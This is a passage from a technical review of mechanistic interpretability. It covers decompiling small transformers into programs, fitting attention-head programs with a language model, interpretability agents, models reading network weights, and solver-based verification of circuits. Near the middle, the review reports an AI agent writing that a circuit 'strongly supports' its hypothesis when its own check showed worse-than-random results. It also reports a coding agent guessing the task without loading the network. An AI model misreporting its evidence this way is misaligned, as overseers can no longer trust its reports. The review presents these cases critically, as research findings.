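After "aab", the shares are 2/4, 1/4 and 1/4, so the depth is 1. After "aaaa", they are 4/5, 0 and 1/5, so the depth is 4. Huang and colleagues infer from samples of the MLP's inputs and outputs that the second line allows "a" when the depth is below 4, "b" when it is above 0, and the end marker when it is 0.

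This is a convincing account of the network, with a match accuracy of 99%, but the code doesn't contain the three rules. They are a human description of a learned function that no primitive could replace. The networks for maximum depths of 2 and 12 gave longer programs, which weight "a" and "b" unequally and correct for the imbalance in later lines.

### How often the method works

Huang and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers with one to four layers on inputs of up to 50 tokens, then tested them on inputs of 51 to 150 tokens. A network counted as generalising if it was right on at least 90% of the longest inputs. For each task, they tried many sizes and settings and kept the network that generalised best, plus some others for comparison. The programs had to match the networks on inputs of all lengths up to 150 tokens.

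Networks generalised on eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and the method extracted a program for all eight. Networks generalised on 14 of 17 formal languages (sets of strings defined by a rule), and the method succeeded on nine of those 14. It failed on every network in this main set that did not generalise.

On the task of finding the most frequent character, pruning shortened the one-layer network's program from 56 lines to 3, and the four-layer network's from 16,201,616 lines to an equivalent 3. Ten networks trained on this task from different random starting weights had seven different sets of surviving connections, but all gave the same program. This suggests that the program captures something the networks share, rather than which head happens to perform the computation in each one.

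Some of the nine languages are very easy, however. The program for strings made only of ones always makes the same prediction. The programs for two others use no attention and only look up the current symbol in a table of permitted next symbols. Even the counting program relies on a table that maps 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and so on. It generalises to longer sequences but has no rule for adding 1 to a number outside its vocabulary.

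### What a failed decompilation means

Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to the networks. They argue that a network that doesn't generalise probably contains no short RASP program to extract. Alternatively, the method may have missed a program that was there.

Some of Huang and colleagues' evidence favours the first reading. Size doesn't explain the failures, since networks of similar sizes both succeeded and failed. When they kept the original layer normalisation, most of the failed networks still couldn't lose many connections without changing their answers. Pruning also seems fairly stable. For 17 of 21 decompiled networks, every successful run with different settings gave a set of connections that either contained the published set or was contained in it.

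But the method does miss things, as its failures on five of the generalising languages show. In all five cases, the network needed its original layer normalisation. One was the bracket language with a maximum depth of 3, on which the network made no errors at any length tested. Changing the 4 to a 3 in the rules above gives a short program for this language. The network may do something more complicated, or it may run a similar program that uses the division by $\sigma$ as one of its steps. The method can't distinguish these possibilities. C-RASP cannot express another of the five languages, so the failure to extract a program for it agrees with the theory, but the network's perfect result on the length test does not.

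The rule also has exceptions in the other direction. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks with different random starting weights for each of the eight algorithmic tasks. None of the networks for the interleaved majority task generalised, yet the method decompiled two of them. For copying in reverse, it decompiled nine networks, although only eight generalised. For copying with unique pairs, all ten networks generalised, but it decompiled only seven. At least six of the 80 networks are therefore exceptions, though some may have been close to one of the two 90% thresholds.

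The range of test lengths also matters, because a network that fails on long inputs often gives erratic answers there, and a program has to reproduce those answers to count as a match. Huang and colleagues checked this with six networks that were nearly perfect up to length 50 and poor on the longest inputs. When the programs had to match only up to length 50, three of the six became decompilable, so their original failure to decompile did not show that they lacked a short program for the inputs they had mastered. The other three still had a match accuracy near zero once the divisor was fixed. Layer normalisation could be the reason, because they do not report a test that both kept the original normalisation and used only short inputs.

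A few failures have a simpler explanation. The network for binary addition got only half of its answers right even on training lengths, so it had not learned the task.

A successful decompilation is thus much more informative than a failed one. A failure means only that gradient descent found no small set of paths that, with the divisors fixed, reproduces the network's answers at every length tested. Testing the method on networks with known programs could show how often it misses a program that exists, but Huang and colleagues applied it only to networks trained in the standard way.

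### What remains untested for language models

Huang and colleagues have not applied the method to a language model. They doubt that a short program could describe an entire language model, because the training data covers grammar, facts and many different tasks. They consider it plausible that language models contain short programs for particular tasks, and point out that other researchers have found induction heads in them. To extract such a program, a researcher would first have to choose the inputs on which it must match the model, and the resulting program could depend on that choice.

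Size would be a serious problem, because the exact translation of GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, has on the order of $10^{26}$ lines by the same formula as before. Pruning in stages avoids writing them out only if the first stage removes nearly all the connections. The matrices would also be much harder to read. The largest vocabularies in the experiments had about 150 tokens, while GPT-2's has more than 50,000, so one token-to-token matrix would have about 2.5 billion entries.

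The versions of GPT-2 that Baroni and colleagues released without layer normalisation would be a natural place to start, because they satisfy the method's main assumption by design. But Baroni and colleagues warn that these models' internals are similar, not identical, to those of the originals, so a program extracted from one of them would still need to be tested separately on GPT-2 itself.

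## Having a language model write programs for attention heads

An exact translation of a transformer into code becomes unmanageable at the size of GPT-2. Hayes and colleagues instead ignore the weights and fit Python programs to recorded attention. They produced programs for all 1,664 attention heads of four language models for about $150, or nine cents per head.

### From attention matrices to Python

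The four models are BERT-base and GPT-2 Small, with 144 heads each, TinyLlama-1.1B, with 704, and Llama-3B, with 672. BERT reads text in both directions, unlike the other three. The procedure has six steps:

1. Run the model on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories, and record every head's attention matrices.
2. Keep the largest 2.5% of the attention weights and list them in a prompt as pairs of tokens.
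3. Ask the language model Claude Sonnet 4 for a function that takes a sentence and returns a full attention matrix. The function can use standard libraries for arithmetic and grammar, so it can look up which word is the subject, for example.
4. Compare the predicted matrix with the real one by weighted IoU. Code that doesn't run scores zero.
5. Show Claude Sonnet 4 the sentences on which the function did best and worst, with the real and predicted attention, and ask for one revision. Keep whichever version does better on new sentences.
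6. Try the finished programs on every head, and give each head the one that fits it best.

One prompt concerns a head in GPT-2's first layer. In the sentence "'He followed me everywhere!' Lily said with a smile", each listed token gives about 97% or more of its attention to itself. The final full stop gives 96.8% to itself and 2.2% to the closing quotation mark. A one-line program in which every token attends to itself would fit this head almost perfectly.

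The search covered fewer than 4,000 candidates across all 1,664 heads, whereas beam search scored nearly 54,000 formulas for each neuron in La Rosa and Gilpin's largest test. Claude Sonnet 4's prior knowledge makes such a small search possible, and the prompt helps by suggesting patterns to look for, such as the previous token, the first token or the head of a phrase.

### Programs written for other heads

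The last step mattered more than the revision or the prompt. For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads and 99.9% of TinyLlama's, the best program was one written for a different head. The program Claude Sonnet 4 wrote from a head's own attention was the best one for only six of GPT-2's 144 heads and one of TinyLlama's 704. If we assigned 704 programs to heads at random, we would also expect about one head to get its best program.

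Choosing from the whole library raised the mean IoU from 0.46 to 0.61 in GPT-2 and from 0.28 to 0.67 in TinyLlama, gains too large to come from near-ties between similar programs. Claude Sonnet 4 was evidently much better at writing a variety of plausible programs than at working out what a particular head does.

A program written for one head can still be a correct hypothesis about another, but its comments describe the head it was written for. Hayes and colleagues had a language model use those comments to sort the programs into six types, then labelled each head with the type of its best program. They report, for example, that syntactic programs account for a larger share of the heads in GPT-2's middle layers. Since nearly all of these programs were written for other heads, a syntactic label is weak evidence that the head tracks syntax.

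### Two sets of scores

Hayes and colleagues give two different sets of figures for how well the best programs fit:

| Model | Mean IoU of best program, main text | Mean IoU of best program, appendix | Mean IoU of the head's own program, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3B | 0.79 | not given | not given |

They don't explain the difference. The figures for the best programs range from 0.61, which corresponds to about 76% of the attention weight being in the right place, to 0.79, which corresponds to about 88%. The programs fit BERT worst. They match most of its heads poorly, and some predict structure that isn't there, such as a diagonal of tokens attending to themselves.

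In the main text, Hayes and colleagues attribute the rise from 0.69 to 0.79 to model size and suggest that heads in larger models specialise in narrower jobs. I would not put much weight on this trend. The appendix describes Llama-3B's scores as generally moderate and GPT-2's matches as more confident, which is the reverse of this trend. TinyLlama's heads could also be matched with about five times as many programs as GPT-2's. When each head was matched only with its own program, TinyLlama's fit was much worse than GPT-2's.

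A high score can also come almost entirely from the first token. Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to the first token and 20% to the previous one, while a program gives 80% to the first token and 20% to the subject of the sentence. If the first token, the previous token and the subject are all different, the program's IoU is 0.8/1.2, or 0.67, which equals TinyLlama's mean in the appendix. A program that puts everything on the first token gets the same score, so one can't tell from the score that the subject rule is wrong and contributes nothing.

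One remedy is to leave out the first token and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) does this when inspecting attention patterns. With this change, the program with the subject rule would score 0. Hayes and colleagues don't report such scores, so it is hard to tell how much their programs capture beyond attention to the first token.

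### What replacing heads shows

The replacement tests go further because they run the programs inside the model. Hayes and colleagues measure how much the model's performance drops at ten levels of replacement, from 5% to 100% of the heads, always replacing the best-matched heads first. Their best result is a 16% rise in perplexity with a quarter of the heads replaced. This result is for TinyStories, the same kind of text they used to fit the programs.

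Programs of the wrong type did far more damage than this, but they are a weak baseline. Many of the first heads replaced are attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token. A program of the wrong type makes such a head copy from words in the middle of the sentence, which probably gives later layers input they never normally receive. Any program that kept the head's attention on the first token would avoid this. The six types also overlap more than Hayes and colleagues intended, and their check for separation failed in all three models.

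Attention sinks also explain why TinyLlama's programs did no better than deletion for roughly the first quarter of its heads. In a model that reads from left to right, the first token can attend only to itself. A head that attends only to that token can't bring in information about the rest of the text, so removing the head does little harm, and a program that replaces it is nearly guaranteed to score well.

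The programs' advantage over deletion in GPT-2 and Llama-3B is better evidence, but part of it may come from preserving attention sinks. An attention sink adds nearly the same vector at every position, and later layers may have come to rely on it. Deletion removes this vector, while a program that attends to the first token keeps it. Replacing every head with the same first-token program, or setting each head's output to its average, could separate this effect from how well the programs describe individual heads. Hayes and colleagues report neither comparison.

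Hayes and colleagues also tested the models on six multiple-choice benchmarks: HellaSwag, PIQA, SciQ, ARC-Easy, Social IQA and COPA. These cover everyday reasoning and school science, which differ greatly from children's stories. Accuracy held up with 30 to 40% of the heads replaced. They conclude that their programs almost completely capture what those heads do.

The deletion results contradict this conclusion for two of the models. Deleting heads did about as little harm as replacing them until roughly half were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. If a model answers the questions equally well without a head, we can't tell from its score whether the program for that head is right. Each test also used only 200 questions, so an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about seven points.

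The benchmarks can at least detect serious damage. With wrong-type programs in a quarter of its heads, Llama-3B scored 48% on PIQA and 26% on ARC-Easy, close to the 50% and about 25% expected from guessing. Once the replaced heads included ones the models needed, the fitted programs did better than deletion. Replacing heads with a higher IoU also raised perplexity less. The programs therefore capture part of what some working heads do, but they do so for far fewer heads than the headline figures suggest.

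### Where a head looks and what it moves

Even a perfect program of this kind would explain only half of a head. Ignoring constant terms, the head adds the following to the residual stream at position $i$:

$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$ as the head reads it, and $W$ is a learned matrix that determines what the head copies from there. The program replaces $A$, while $W$ and $x_j$ still come from the network. In the Aunt Sally example, a program can specify that the induction head looks at the token after the earlier "Aunt", but the network's $W$ turns this into a higher score for "Sally". A head with the same attention pattern but the opposite sign in $W$ would make "Sally" less likely, and the same program would fit both heads equally well.

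The program also takes the text as input, whereas the real head takes the residual stream. If a researcher overwrites an activation in an earlier layer, the head's attention may shift, but the program's prediction stays the same. Hayes and colleagues call their replacements interchange interventions, but the replacements don't swap activations between two inputs, so they don't test whether the head and the program respond alike to such changes. Averages over sampled sentences also can't rule out rare sentences on which the two disagree; ruling those out requires a proof.

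### Agents that run their own experiments

Claude Sonnet 4 saw a summary and got one chance to revise. An agent can instead choose its own experiments, which should help it tell a real mechanism from a coincidence. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) built an agent called HYVE and tested it on 84 small transformers whose mechanisms they knew. Each network started as a RASP program compiled into weights, and other researchers had then retrained it to look more like an ordinary network.

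HYVE receives the circuit and a few example inputs and outputs, and has to explain each component. It looks at the component's activations, proposes a role, and writes code for an experiment that could refute the proposal. If the experiment refutes it, HYVE tries again, up to three times. For example, one network outputs the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". HYVE proposed that the first MLP detects "x", then swapped the MLP's activations between "x" and other tokens. The outputs changed as if the tokens themselves had changed.

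With the best language model for each measure, HYVE sorted 79% of components correctly into five categories, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common category. It also described 83% of the tasks correctly. Its detailed descriptions were weaker, with a top score of 0.59 out of 1. The circuits average only two components.

Khan and colleagues found that the stronger models nearly always based their hypotheses on what they had observed, and that most problems arose in testing those hypotheses. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest experiments, but only 52% of its code ran without an error. Claude Sonnet 4.6's code ran 93% of the time, but its experiments often failed to test the whole claim. Without the tests, Claude described 65% of tasks correctly, down from 75%.

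A correct answer doesn't show that an agent investigated the network. Across 31 of the tasks, the general-purpose coding agent Claude Code gave as many correct descriptions as HYVE did with the same underlying model. But it intervened on the network in only 15 cases, relied on observation alone in 12, and guessed the task from the examples without loading the network in 4.

Khan and colleagues also tried HYVE on ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight correctly and two partly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had described the most tasks correctly in the small networks, explained only one correctly because it often mistook signals that accompanied the answer for causes of it. Success on compiled programs may therefore not carry over to ordinary language models, though this test covered only one circuit.

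An agent may already know the answers if it is tested on published circuits instead. Haklay and colleagues asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain six circuits from earlier papers. Its explanations came fairly close to the experts', but so did those of the same model when it was given a fixed set of results and could not run experiments. The researchers found signs that Claude had memorised at least one circuit and could guess others from superficial cues.

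The published answers were not always right either. Researchers had described one head in the small language model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but on 150 ordinary texts, it gave that token the most attention in only 42% of cases. Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a test that needs no published answer. If an agent assigns two components the same function, swapping one for the other should make little difference.

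Agents can also misreport their own evidence. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes a report in which an agent wrote that a circuit "strongly supports" its hypothesis, although a check in the same report had shown that the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance, which is worse than random. Readers can't detect such errors from the conclusion alone, so the code and results need checking along with the prose.

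### Finding mechanisms in the weights

The most ambitious version of this idea doesn't use recorded activations. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could read and edit a network's raw weights. In one experiment, it read 17,253 numbers from a small network and, without running any code, named the game the network had been trained to play.

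That demonstration is less impressive than it sounds. The prompt labelled the inputs with names such as "agent" and "moving objects". Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, showed that a person could recognise most of the games from a heatmap made with three lines of Python. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, repeated one of the examples with a much smaller open model.

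A result about attention heads is more convincing. In three small language models, Astra used the weights to identify exactly the same copying heads that measurements did. Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that Astra used a technique human researchers had already published. That makes the result less surprising but no less correct. The result also complements the work of Hayes and colleagues, because the weights include the matrix that determines what a head copies.

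Astra also found a mechanism in an ordinary language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, which tends to repeat itself until it reaches its length limit. Using the weights and a limited number of runs, Astra traced the loops to one direction that the MLPs in two layers write into the residual stream. It then subtracted this direction from 0.016% of the model's weights. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, the share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 93% to 33%, and accuracy rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

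Astra correctly predicted what the edit would do, so this is a successful causal test. But a third of the answers still hit the limit, so the explanation is incomplete. It also describes only a direction, not the steps by which a loop starts. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, got the same improvement with a standard optimisation method that changed an eighth as many weights. Adding a fixed vector to the residual stream worked too. A good edit therefore doesn't require much understanding of the network beyond the direction.

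*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) tests whether a model reads weights or recognises a familiar dataset. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of animals and vehicles. The vehicles are usually outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 of the ten, but Ahmed moved them to 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude correctly grouped these four outputs together but named them according to the usual order, so every name was wrong. When Ahmed scrambled the weights, Claude also guessed CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence.

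Claude had no tools in these tests, and most were run only once. Still, they show a specific way a model can combine correct arithmetic with an invented meaning. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) also finds that language models can read a network's input layer, where the weights connect directly to things that have names. The middle layers, where most of an algorithm would be, are harder to read.

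Models do better when they can write code. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) gave Astra 1,461 problems on small networks. Astra could use Python but was allowed no training and at most 50 runs of a network. It solved 83% of the problems, including all 448 whose answers follow from the weights alone. One such problem is to find the largest output a network can produce and an input that produces it. But most of the 448 involve building or modifying a network, and only 64 involve analyzing one.

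When the answer depended on real data that Astra couldn't see, it solved 52% of the problems about reading a network's properties and 56% of those about verifying a claim. In the failures that Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani analysed, Astra had relied on false assumptions without checking them, for example by treating a nonlinear network as linear. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did much better on a sample of the hardest problems. Reading the weights more carefully can't remove all of the remaining difficulty, because they don't record which inputs the network will receive.

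## Proving or refuting a program with a solver

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver can determine whether a program and a network disagree on any input in a given set. It takes a formula that joins arithmetic conditions with "and", "or" and "not", and searches for values of the variables that make the formula true. It either returns such values or proves that none exist by ruling out every case. On difficult formulas, it may run out of time or return "unknown".

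To compare a circuit $C$ with a program $P$, a researcher asks for the opposite of what they hope to prove:

$$\exists x \in D:\; C(x) \neq P(x)$$

The solver searches for an input $x$ in the domain $D$ on which the circuit and the program disagree. Any such input is a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exists, the circuit and the program agree on all of $D$.

Suppose a circuit computes $h = \max(0,\, a+b-1)$ and answers yes if $h$ exceeds 0.5, while the program answers yes if $a$ and $b$ both exceed 0.5. If $a$ and $b$ can only be 0 or 1, the solver can prove that the two always agree by splitting the maximum into two cases. When $a+b$ is at most 1, $h$ is 0 and both answers are no. Otherwise $a$ and $b$ are both 1, so $h$ is 1 and both answers are yes. But if $a$ and $b$ can be any numbers from 0 to 1, the solver can return the counterexample $a = b = 0.7$, where the program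 answers yes and the circuit, with $h = 0.4$, answers no. A proof of agreement therefore needs to state which inputs it covers.

### A program refuted by three tokens

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) used such queries on two circuits based on ones from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram et al., 2025). One circuit decides whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark, and the other counts brackets. Somani trained a small network to reproduce each circuit's answers on a bounded set of short inputs, then used the solver to compare a program with this network instead of the circuit.

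Both programs had matched every example in the data used to select them. The solver proved the bracket program correct on its whole domain, but it refuted the quote program with the input `! " !`. For this input, the program chose a double quotation mark, but the circuit chose a single one. The only quotation mark in the input is a double one, so the program's choice was apparently correct for the task, even though it didn't match the circuit's.

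In counterexample-guided search, this input would be added to the examples, and the next candidate would have to choose a single quotation mark for it. That rules out every program that just copies the type of the only mark present. If no program in the language meets the new requirement, the language needs another condition or variable. Somani proposes using counterexamples to extend the language automatically, but has not yet done so. The refutation covers only the restricted type of program that Somani tried.

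### Exact and average agreement

Proving a transformer correct from examples alone can require testing every possible input. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, prove this for an idealised transformer that reads $n$ bits. With one extra attention head and six extra numbers in the residual stream, such a transformer can detect one particular input and give the wrong answer there, while staying correct everywhere else. Each of the $2^n$ inputs has its own faulty transformer of this kind, and each example exposes only one of them, so ruling them all out for 30 bits would take over a billion examples.

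Training might never produce such networks, but an experiment suggests that similar errors do occur. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis trained transformers to judge whether a proposed sum of two binary numbers was correct. At each of three lengths, 150 networks made no errors in two checks of up to 20,000 pairs of numbers each. On held-out pairs, 10 of the 150 networks for 10-bit numbers made errors, with a median of five errors in about 3.1 million test cases. For 12-bit numbers, 44 of the 150 made errors.

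No two of the ten faulty 10-bit networks failed on the same case, so exposing them all takes ten well-chosen examples. Random sampling would need 3,010,601 examples, nearly the whole test set, for a 95% chance of exposing all ten. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis suggest using counterexamples from a trusted verifier instead. A solver can provide them because it works from the network's weights as well as its answers.

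### Four properties of a circuit

Somani also applied the solver directly to circuits, to check properties beyond equivalence. In the following table, a circuit's "choice" is the candidate token (for example, one of the two types of quotation mark) with the highest logit.

| Property | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| Equivalence | Circuit and program make the same choice on every input in the domain. |
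| Edge necessity | For each connection in the circuit, setting it to zero changes the choice on at least one input. |
| Invariance | Inputs that differ only in irrelevant ways, such as the text inside a string, lead to the same choice. |
| Robustness | The choice stays the same when every number in the final residual stream shifts by up to $\epsilon$. |

Robustness covers infinitely many shifts, so nobody can test it by running the circuit. It becomes simple if the network has no normalisation before its output. The logit of token $t$ is then $u_t \cdot r + b_t$, where $r$ is the final residual stream and $u_t$ and $b_t$ are fixed. Suppose the chosen token $y$ leads its rival $t$ by a margin $m$. The worst possible shift moves every entry of $r$ against $y$, and reduces the lead by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute differences between $u_y$ and $u_t$. The choice is therefore safe as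 long as

$$\epsilon < \frac{m}{\sum_k |u_{y,k} - u_{t,k}|}$$

With a lead of 0.6 and differences that add up to 40, any $\epsilon$ below 0.015 is safe.

Somani's first test was a transformer with about 8,000 parameters. It learned to close quotation marks and to choose between square and curly closing brackets, with 128 possible inputs per task. A quote circuit with three connections and a bracket circuit with six both passed all four checks. Somani acknowledges that running the circuits on all 128 inputs would also have established equivalence, so the robustness result is more valuable.

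The robustness result also did not fully carry over to a second network with the same design. The answer was "unknown" on half the inputs of each task, because the network's normalisation step consisted of linear pieces and a tiny shift could cross from one piece to the next, where the proof no longer applied. Somani found no wrong choice there, and a network without normalisation passed.

### Making a larger model encodable

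A solver for linear arithmetic can't handle GPT-2's exponentials, square roots and divisions. Somani therefore trained a new model the same size as GPT-2 Small. It uses sparsemax instead of softmax, and its neurons use LeakyReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a constant. Both functions consist of linear pieces, so the solver can treat them case by case. Somani then removed layer normalisation through further training. The finished model's loss on ordinary web text was 3.206, compared with 3.134 for a standard GPT-2 trained on the same data.

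That left the attention scores, which multiply queries by keys. When both numbers in a product are unknown, the formula is no longer linear, and with 768 numbers at each position it becomes intractable. Somani replaced the attention pattern of selected heads with a program, as Hayes and colleagues did, and kept the learned matrices that determine what a head copies. For any given text, the program's output is a constant, so the formula no longer multiplies these unknowns together.

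### Circuits that were almost exact

Somani had to find the circuits before installing any programs. In each attempt, Somani chose a circuit using one set of prompts and tested it on new ones. All prompts used so far could then be used to choose the next circuit.

| Prompts for choosing the circuit | Fresh prompts | Quote circuit correct on | Bracket circuit correct on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
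| 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

The second bracket circuit's average score of 99.6% looks excellent, but its one error rules out equivalence. The third bracket circuit made no errors, but it had 340 connections and included all 144 of the model's attention heads, so it did little to narrow down where the computation happens. The third quote circuit had only 17 connections and got one prompt wrong. Circuits for both tasks had seemed perfect in a pilot study, but the study's 128 prompts were 16 templates repeated eight times each.

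Both tasks require the same algorithm, which finds the opening symbol and copies its type. Somani concludes that the difference lies in how the model distributes the computation. The search may also have missed a smaller exact circuit, since nothing proves that all 144 heads are necessary.

### Programs the network did not need

Somani then stopped looking for a circuit that would hold for new prompts and defined the domain as only the 1,280 quote prompts in the last row. The chosen circuit used two attention heads, one in layer 7 and one in layer 9. Somani found a program for each head by search, installed both programs in the model, and retrained it to repair the damage.

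This had already caused trouble in the small model. Plain retraining restored the right answers, but the network produced them without relying on the programs. When Somani penalised this, the mechanism moved to a later head. The programs remained necessary only after Somani also replaced that head and trained against bypasses in both the circuit and the full model.

In the larger model, even the stricter training failed. Two runs of 10,000 steps did not reach perfect agreement. Another run did, but removing both programs changed none of the full model's choices.

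To find out where the bypass came from, Somani tested the original model, before installing any programs. With both heads set to zero, it still made the right choice on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts (98.1%). The result was the same when Somani installed the programs without retraining and then removed them. Removing the whole circuit left 710 correct choices, not far above the 640 expected from guessing. The model had a backup route from the start, and retraining only extended it to the remaining 24 prompts. Even a perfect account of the two original heads would have left out a route that was enough for nearly the whole task.

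### A circuit that passes every check

Somani solved this by freezing every parameter outside the two program heads, so training could adjust only what those heads write into the residual stream. When the heads are set to zero, the adjusted parameters have no effect, and the rest of the model behaves exactly as it did before training. This calibration therefore cannot create a new bypass, whatever data or penalties it uses. The old backup route remains and still produces correct answers on 1,256 prompts.

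Adjusting a single number per head was enough to make all 1,280 choices correct. The final version adjusted the heads' learned matrices instead, because this gave the best perplexity on ordinary text (25.6, compared with 24.7 before the programs went in). The layer 9 head turned out to be redundant. Somani had planned to require that each head be necessary by itself, and openly changed this criterion. A new search for the circuit dropped the layer 9 head and left three connections:

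$$\text{embedding} \rightarrow \text{first MLP} \rightarrow \text{program head in layer 7} \rightarrow \text{choice of quotation mark}$$

This circuit has all four properties on the 1,280 prompts. Cutting any one of its connections changes the choice on 640 of the prompts. Shifts of up to 0.015 change none of its choices, which exceeds the 0.01 that Somani required. The whole check took 67 seconds.

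No solver search was necessary, because the program's output and the sign of every neuron's input are known for each prompt, which reduces the circuit to arithmetic on exact fractions. The equivalence result therefore amounts to running the circuit on 1,280 prompts without rounding errors. Here too, only the robustness result covers more than the listed cases.

The proof is about a rebuilt model, so it does not show that the original layer 7 head followed the program. It also does not cover other prompts, and Somani reports a counterexample among shorter inputs outside the proof's domain. The edges are necessary only inside the isolated circuit, because the full model can still use its backup route. Somani has not verified a bracket circuit at this scale.

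The copy of the model that the checker receives may also differ from the model that runs. *TorchLean* (2026) points out that if the copy has the wrong attention mask, the certificate is still valid, but not for the intended computation. It addresses this by running and verifying networks from a single shared description in the proof assistant Lean. Somani compared the logits of the running model and the checker's copy and found that they differed by at most about one part in a hundred million.

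### Training networks with few connections

Somani had to rebuild a finished model to get a small circuit. Gao and colleagues instead trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix, and in their sparsest models about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then pruned the models on 20 simple tasks, fixing each removed part at its average activation. At the same task performance, the circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those from an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

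Their circuit for closing strings has nine connections. The first MLP computes two values, one that detects an opening quotation mark and one that gives its type. A later attention head uses the first value to find the quotation mark and copies the second. Somani's three-connection circuit has the same broad structure.

Gao and colleagues used a circuit for nested lists to predict a model's errors. The circuit determines whether a list ends with one closing bracket or two by estimating the depth from the average number of opening brackets per token. Two brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but two in 200 tokens give 0.01, which is less than a single bracket gives in a short list. They therefore predicted that the model would treat long nested lists as flat, and the complete, unpruned model did. Unmatched brackets in a comment made it treat flat lists as nested. These errors are strong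 evidence for the explanation because they occurred on inputs unlike those used to find the circuit. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and finds that many of the nonzero ones can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, so Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match the most capable models.

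Small circuits can also be wrong. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduced the main result on natural language, then pruned a model for a nonsense task: putting "when" after female names and "is" after male ones. About 30 nodes achieved over 95% accuracy, compared with about ten nodes for choosing "she" or "he". In another circuit, a node that responded to female names after pruning had responded to male names in the original model.

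Drori also pruned a model 100 times for sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". The two names in the pruning data always had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. Of the 77 runs that reached the target performance, many found a circuit that failed completely when both names had the same gender, although the full model was right on 81% of such sentences. Drori mostly set removed parts to zero, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Using zeros gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Even if a solver proved that a program matched such a circuit perfectly, the program would still misdescribe the model.

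### Proofs about networks nobody rebuilt

One way to address this is to verify the circuit against the network itself. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) joins an image classifier and a circuit from it so that both receive the same input. A verifier searches the neighbourhood of a given image for an input on which their outputs differ by more than a set tolerance. Circuits that had passed tests on sampled images stayed within this tolerance throughout only 9.5 to 46.5% of the neighbourhoods, depending on the dataset. Circuits built with the verifier did so in all of them and were only slightly larger, but each took 3 to 50 minutes to find instead of less than a second. These proofs show that a circuit is enough to reproduce the network's output, but not what algorithm it runs.

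*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves statements about individual heads in GPT-2 Small. Earlier researchers had found two heads in the first layer that attend to a previous copy of the current word. The paper tests whether each head can be proved to keep its main target when every number in the input embeddings may shift by up to 0.0005. The proof succeeded on all 60 test prompts for one head, but on only one prompt for the other. The second head might still keep its target on the other 59 prompts, because the method may overestimate how far attention can move. Even without any shift, though, that head found the earlier copy on only 36 of the 60 prompts.

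*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) issues certificates for replacement layers in language models, but these record errors measured on particular prompts, so they are not proofs. The replacements also copy the original weights, so their accuracy shows that the copying worked, not that anyone has found a simpler description.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used an explanation to prove something about every possible input. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. According to their explanation, the single attention head attends much more strongly to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. One can prove a network's accuracy by running it on all 16.8 million lists, but an accurate explanation should make a shorter proof possible:

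| Proof | Average accuracy guaranteed | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Treat attention and copying separately | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use the explanation in more detail | 70.2% | 2 million |

The second proof checks only lists with at most three different numbers and derives a bound for all the others. It needs about four million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy. The third loses far more because a proof has to assume that everything the explanation leaves out does as much harm as possible, so small irregularities that cancel out in practice add up in the proof. The lost accuracy therefore indicates how much of the network's computation the explanation leaves out.

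Gross and colleagues had to write their proof strategies by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to generate such proofs from a crosscoder, which describes the activations of several layers with one shared set of directions. The method gave meaningful guarantees for single MLP layers of a small language model that writes children's stories. For the whole model, the errors added up until the guarantee no longer ruled out any level of performance.

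## Directions found by gradient descent

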